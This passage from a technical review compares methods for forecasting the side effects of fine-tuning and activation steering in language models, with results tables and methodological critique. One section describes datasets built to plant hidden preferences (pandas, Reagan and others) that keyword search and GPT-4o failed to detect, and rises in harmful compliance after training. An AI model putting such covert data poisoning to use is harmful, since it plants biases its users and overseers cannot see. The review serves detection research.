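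Chen and colleagues prove that these sums are Shapley values. The players are changes to the weights, whereas in a knockout study they are components that a researcher removes. The value of a set of changes is the predicted fall in validation loss after one training step that makes only those changes. If the prediction includes cross terms between weights, the Shapley values don't reveal the signs of those terms, just as with knockouts. The practical version omits cross terms, so each weight's Shapley value is its own predicted effect, and interpreting it as a Shapley value adds no information.

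To protect old abilities without examples of them, DualSFT first trains the model briefly on 5 per cent of the data. It then measures how far the model's predictions have drifted from the original model's on 2,048 held-out examples, giving the most weight to those where the original was confident. The gradient of this drift becomes part of $v_d$. After scoring, training restarts from the original weights.

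The table shows results for Llama-3.2-3B after training on programming problems. The first column of figures averages the results of four tests, which cover science, everyday physical reasoning, general knowledge and mathematics.

| Training | Other abilities (%) | Programming (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.9 | 28.7 |
| All weights, all data | 45.2 | 44.7 |
| 5% of weights, by Fisher information | 47.6 | 43.3 |
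| 5% of weights, by DualSFT | 49.8 | 44.5 |
| All weights, random 10% of data | 50.4 | 38.6 |
| 5% of weights and 10% of data, by DualSFT | 50.5 | 43.7 |

With the same number of trainable weights, DualSFT preserved other abilities better than scoring weights by Fisher information did, and it learned slightly more programming. Part of the advantage came from a correction for curvature, but a version without it still scored 49.1 and 43.9. The comparison between the two scoring methods is fair, and it favours the one that accounts for both tasks. However, the study didn't test a random mask over the weights, only random selections of data.

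Compared with training on a random tenth of the data, the full DualSFT method caused only slightly less forgetting, but the model learned much more programming. TALR, which reweights the training data instead of choosing model weights, had a slightly better overall balance between learning and forgetting than the best version of DualSFT on all three models tested.

In the experiment most relevant to forecasting, Chen and colleagues scored many masks of equal size, trained the model with each for 50, 200 or 500 steps, and ranked the masks by the resulting validation loss. The rank correlation between forecast and outcome was 0.79, although it fell over longer runs. Without the brief training beforehand or the curvature correction, it was only 0.21. The validation loss combines gains on the new task with declines elsewhere, so a score could predict it well without predicting the side effects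 separately.

The curvature correction alone raised the correlation from 0.49 to 0.79, a larger gain than the published formula seems to allow. The formula multiplies the correction by half the learning rate, which was 0.00002 for this model, and by the typical size of a weight's gradient, which is usually far below 1. A correction that small should hardly change a ranking, so either the method used in practice scales it differently or something else explains the gain.

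Chen and colleagues also checked whether leaving out the cross terms changed the ranking of weights. In the parts of the model where they could calculate the cross terms, the rankings with and without them had a correlation of 0.90. This agreement is reassuring for a single small step, but less so for complete training runs, given the large cross terms that Shiromani found.

### Predicting behaviour from the training data

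Some side effects come from patterns in the data that nobody notices. In subliminal learning, for example, a model picks up a preference from training examples that never mention it. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, try to detect this before training. They run the original model on the training examples and average each layer's internal vector at the last token over all the examples. They then ask the model test questions while adding a multiple of each layer's average to that layer's internal vectors, and count how often the unwanted behaviour appears.

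They built four datasets that would make a model favour pandas, New York City, Ronald Reagan or the UK, and removed anything visibly related to the target. Neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o found a problem in the data. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each target as its favourite animal, place or leader.

| Target | Before training (%) | Predicted (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
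| Pandas | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| UK | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The predictions were close for pandas and the UK. The method correctly forecast that the model would name Reagan more often, but not that it would name him almost every time. It also forecast a rise for New York City, but the rate collapsed. Fine-tuning on ordinary data without the hidden bias also made the model stop naming New York, so the collapse may be a general effect of fine-tuning that the averaged vectors don't capture.

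Wang and colleagues also predicted how often the model would comply with harmful requests after training on four harmless-looking or insecure datasets. Before training, it complied 40.75 per cent of the time.

| Training data | Predicted (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions that discuss safety | 47.3 | 41.9 |
| Instructions that do not | 52.1 | 44.9 |
| Secure code | 45.1 | 47.9 |
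| Insecure code | 44.9 | 45.4 |

All four rates rose, as predicted. But the method rated both sets of instructions as riskier than both sets of code, and the real order was the reverse.

Getting the direction right in seven of the eight tests is less impressive than it sounds. Wang and colleagues tried several strengths for the added vectors, starting from zero, and reported the "best result". For the two sets of instructions, the result they reported was the highest rate they found, even though a lower strength came closer to the real outcome. If they chose the highest rate each time, the method could never have forecast a fall, because zero strength gives the original rate.

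The method takes about 450 seconds on one graphics processor for Qwen3-14B, compared with 1,700 to 2,500 seconds for training. It could be useful as a warning that prompts closer testing. It can't identify which weights to freeze, and Wang and colleagues tested it only on datasets in which every example carried the bias.

### Predicting the result of a run from its first steps

A developer can also run the first part of the real training and forecast the result from it. In *TuneAhead*, Luo, Long and colleagues (2026) train for 100 steps and record ten measurements, including how much the loss fluctuates and how much it changes when they disturb the weights slightly. They combine these with 14 properties of the dataset, such as its size and share of near-duplicates. Gradient-boosted trees fitted to earlier runs then predict the final score from these 24 numbers.

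One study collected more than 1,300 LoRA runs on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with different datasets and settings, and predicted each model's MMLU score from facts about the dataset and measurements from a trial run. On 370 held-out runs, the typical error was 1.5 percentage points, and 95 per cent of forecasts were within 3 points. Using only the dataset facts or only the trial measurements more than doubled the error. Extending the trial to 200 steps barely improved the forecasts.

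This accuracy depends on having many past runs of the same model. The error was 5.0 points with 400 runs of Llama-3-8B and 3.8 points with 450 runs of the much smaller Qwen2-0.5B. Luo and colleagues say that a very different model would need its own set of runs.

The forecasts are accurate enough to reduce wasted training. A developer who wanted a score of at least 55 per cent and fully trained only the runs predicted to reach it would save 58 per cent of the computing time and keep 94.5 per cent of the successful runs. The same approach could forecast a side effect, such as worse French translation, if the developer had measured it after every earlier run. It would not show which component caused the side effect, and it could not forecast an effect that nobody had thought to measure.

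### Forecasting the side effects of steering

Researchers have made more progress forecasting the side effects of activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the residual stream while a model runs and leaves its weights unchanged. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured how pushing a model towards one behaviour, such as being concise, changed its scores on 66 others. In three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, between a third and a half of the tested pairs of steered and measured behaviours showed a significant side effect.

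These effects often depended on which of the two traits was steered. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18 to 26 per cent had opposite signs. The similarity between two steering vectors is the same in either order, so it can't predict such cases. It explained at most 23 per cent of the variation in the effects.

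The one-step formula for plain gradient descent has the same limitation. To first order, a training step on task A changes the loss on task B by as much as a step on B with the same learning rate changes the loss on A. If fine-tuning also has one-sided side effects, a forecast based on this formula would miss the asymmetry.

Ong and colleagues therefore represent the behaviour they steer and the behaviour they measure differently. Their forecast for the effect of steering behaviour $i$ on behaviour $j$ is

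$$\hat{M}_{ij} = (W v_i) \cdot r_j ,$$

where $v_i$ is the steering vector, $W$ is a matrix that estimates how a change in one layer carries through to a later one, and $r_j$ is a probe that detects behaviour $j$ in the later layer. They fit $W$ and the probes to the model's ordinary outputs, without any steering.

The method got the direction right for 68 to 78 per cent of the effects it predicted to be largest, compared with 50 to 58 per cent for always guessing the more common direction. Its predictions for a new steering vector had a rank correlation of 0.35 to 0.39 with the measured effects, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for similarity. It was worse at predicting size. Ranking behaviours by how much they tend to change under any steering identified the largest effects better. Performing the steering and reading the result with the same probes gave only slightly better correlations overall,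 so most of the remaining error probably comes from the probes.

Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, studied smaller units, the features of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's internal vector as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary, and each direction is a feature. Duan steered 300 features in each of four models and measured whether each feature had a consistent effect and how many other features it disturbed. A regression predicted these results from properties known before steering, such as how closely a feature's direction resembles those of its neighbours.

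The regression beat simple baselines in all four models, but its practical value varied. In GPT-2 Small, features predicted to be clean had more consistent effects and disturbed fewer other features than those predicted to be messy. Only the difference in consistency was significant in Pythia-70M, and only the difference in disturbance was significant in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. The most useful predictor also changed from model to model. Duan concludes that the general method carries over to new models but no single predictor does, so a developer would first have to steer a sample of features in each new model.

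Fine-tuning is harder to forecast than steering. A steering vector is known in advance, enters at a chosen layer and is the same for every input, whereas fine-tuning changes weights in many layers, with effects that depend on the input. The direction of change also shifts as the model learns. The matrix $W$ works because the layers it describes stay fixed, but training may change them. These forecasts are therefore most likely to work for brief fine-tuning of a few early weights, where the change to the stream is small and later layers stay frozen.

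### How do the forecasts compare?

| Method | What it needs | What it predicts | How well it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolated scores | A tiny trial run and a good value of $K$ | Which components will matter after training | Found 28–36% of the top 50 |
| DualSFT | Brief training, and gradients for new and old abilities | Which weights and examples give the best balance | Correlation of 0.79 with outcomes over at most 500 steps |
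| Averaged data vectors | The training data and a test for the behaviour | Whether an unwanted behaviour will grow | Right direction in seven of eight tests, but unreliable sizes |
| TuneAhead | 100 training steps and hundreds of past runs | The final score on a chosen test | Typical error of 1.5 points on the main model, 3.8 to 5.0 on two others |
| Steering forecast by Ong and colleagues | Ordinary outputs and a probe for each behaviour | Whether steering will strengthen or weaken other behaviours | Right direction for 68–78% of the largest forecasts |
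| Feature screening by Duan | A sample of features already steered | Which features will have clean effects | Better on both measures in one model of four |

The three methods that best forecast fine-tuning all use information about the new task that a knockout doesn't provide, either from the task's gradients or from a short training run. TuneAhead gives the most accurate numbers, but only for a test chosen in advance. DualSFT is the most useful for choosing a mask, because it accounts for what the model could lose as well as gain.

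None of these methods uses measured interactions between components to forecast the side effects of fine-tuning. Gong and colleagues checked conditional co-ablation only against further ablations. CLUE came closest, since it used AND and OR gates to choose neurons for unlearning, but it did not test whether those gates predicted which other abilities would get worse. The argument for replacing single knockouts with interaction measurements depends on those measurements leading a developer to a safer mask, and none of these studies shows that they would.

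A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could take components whose removal doesn't harm French translation and divide them into two equal groups, one with strong interactions on French text and one with weak interactions. They would separately train each of these groups and a random group of the same size until the model had learned a new task equally well in all three cases, then compare how much worse it had become at French translation.
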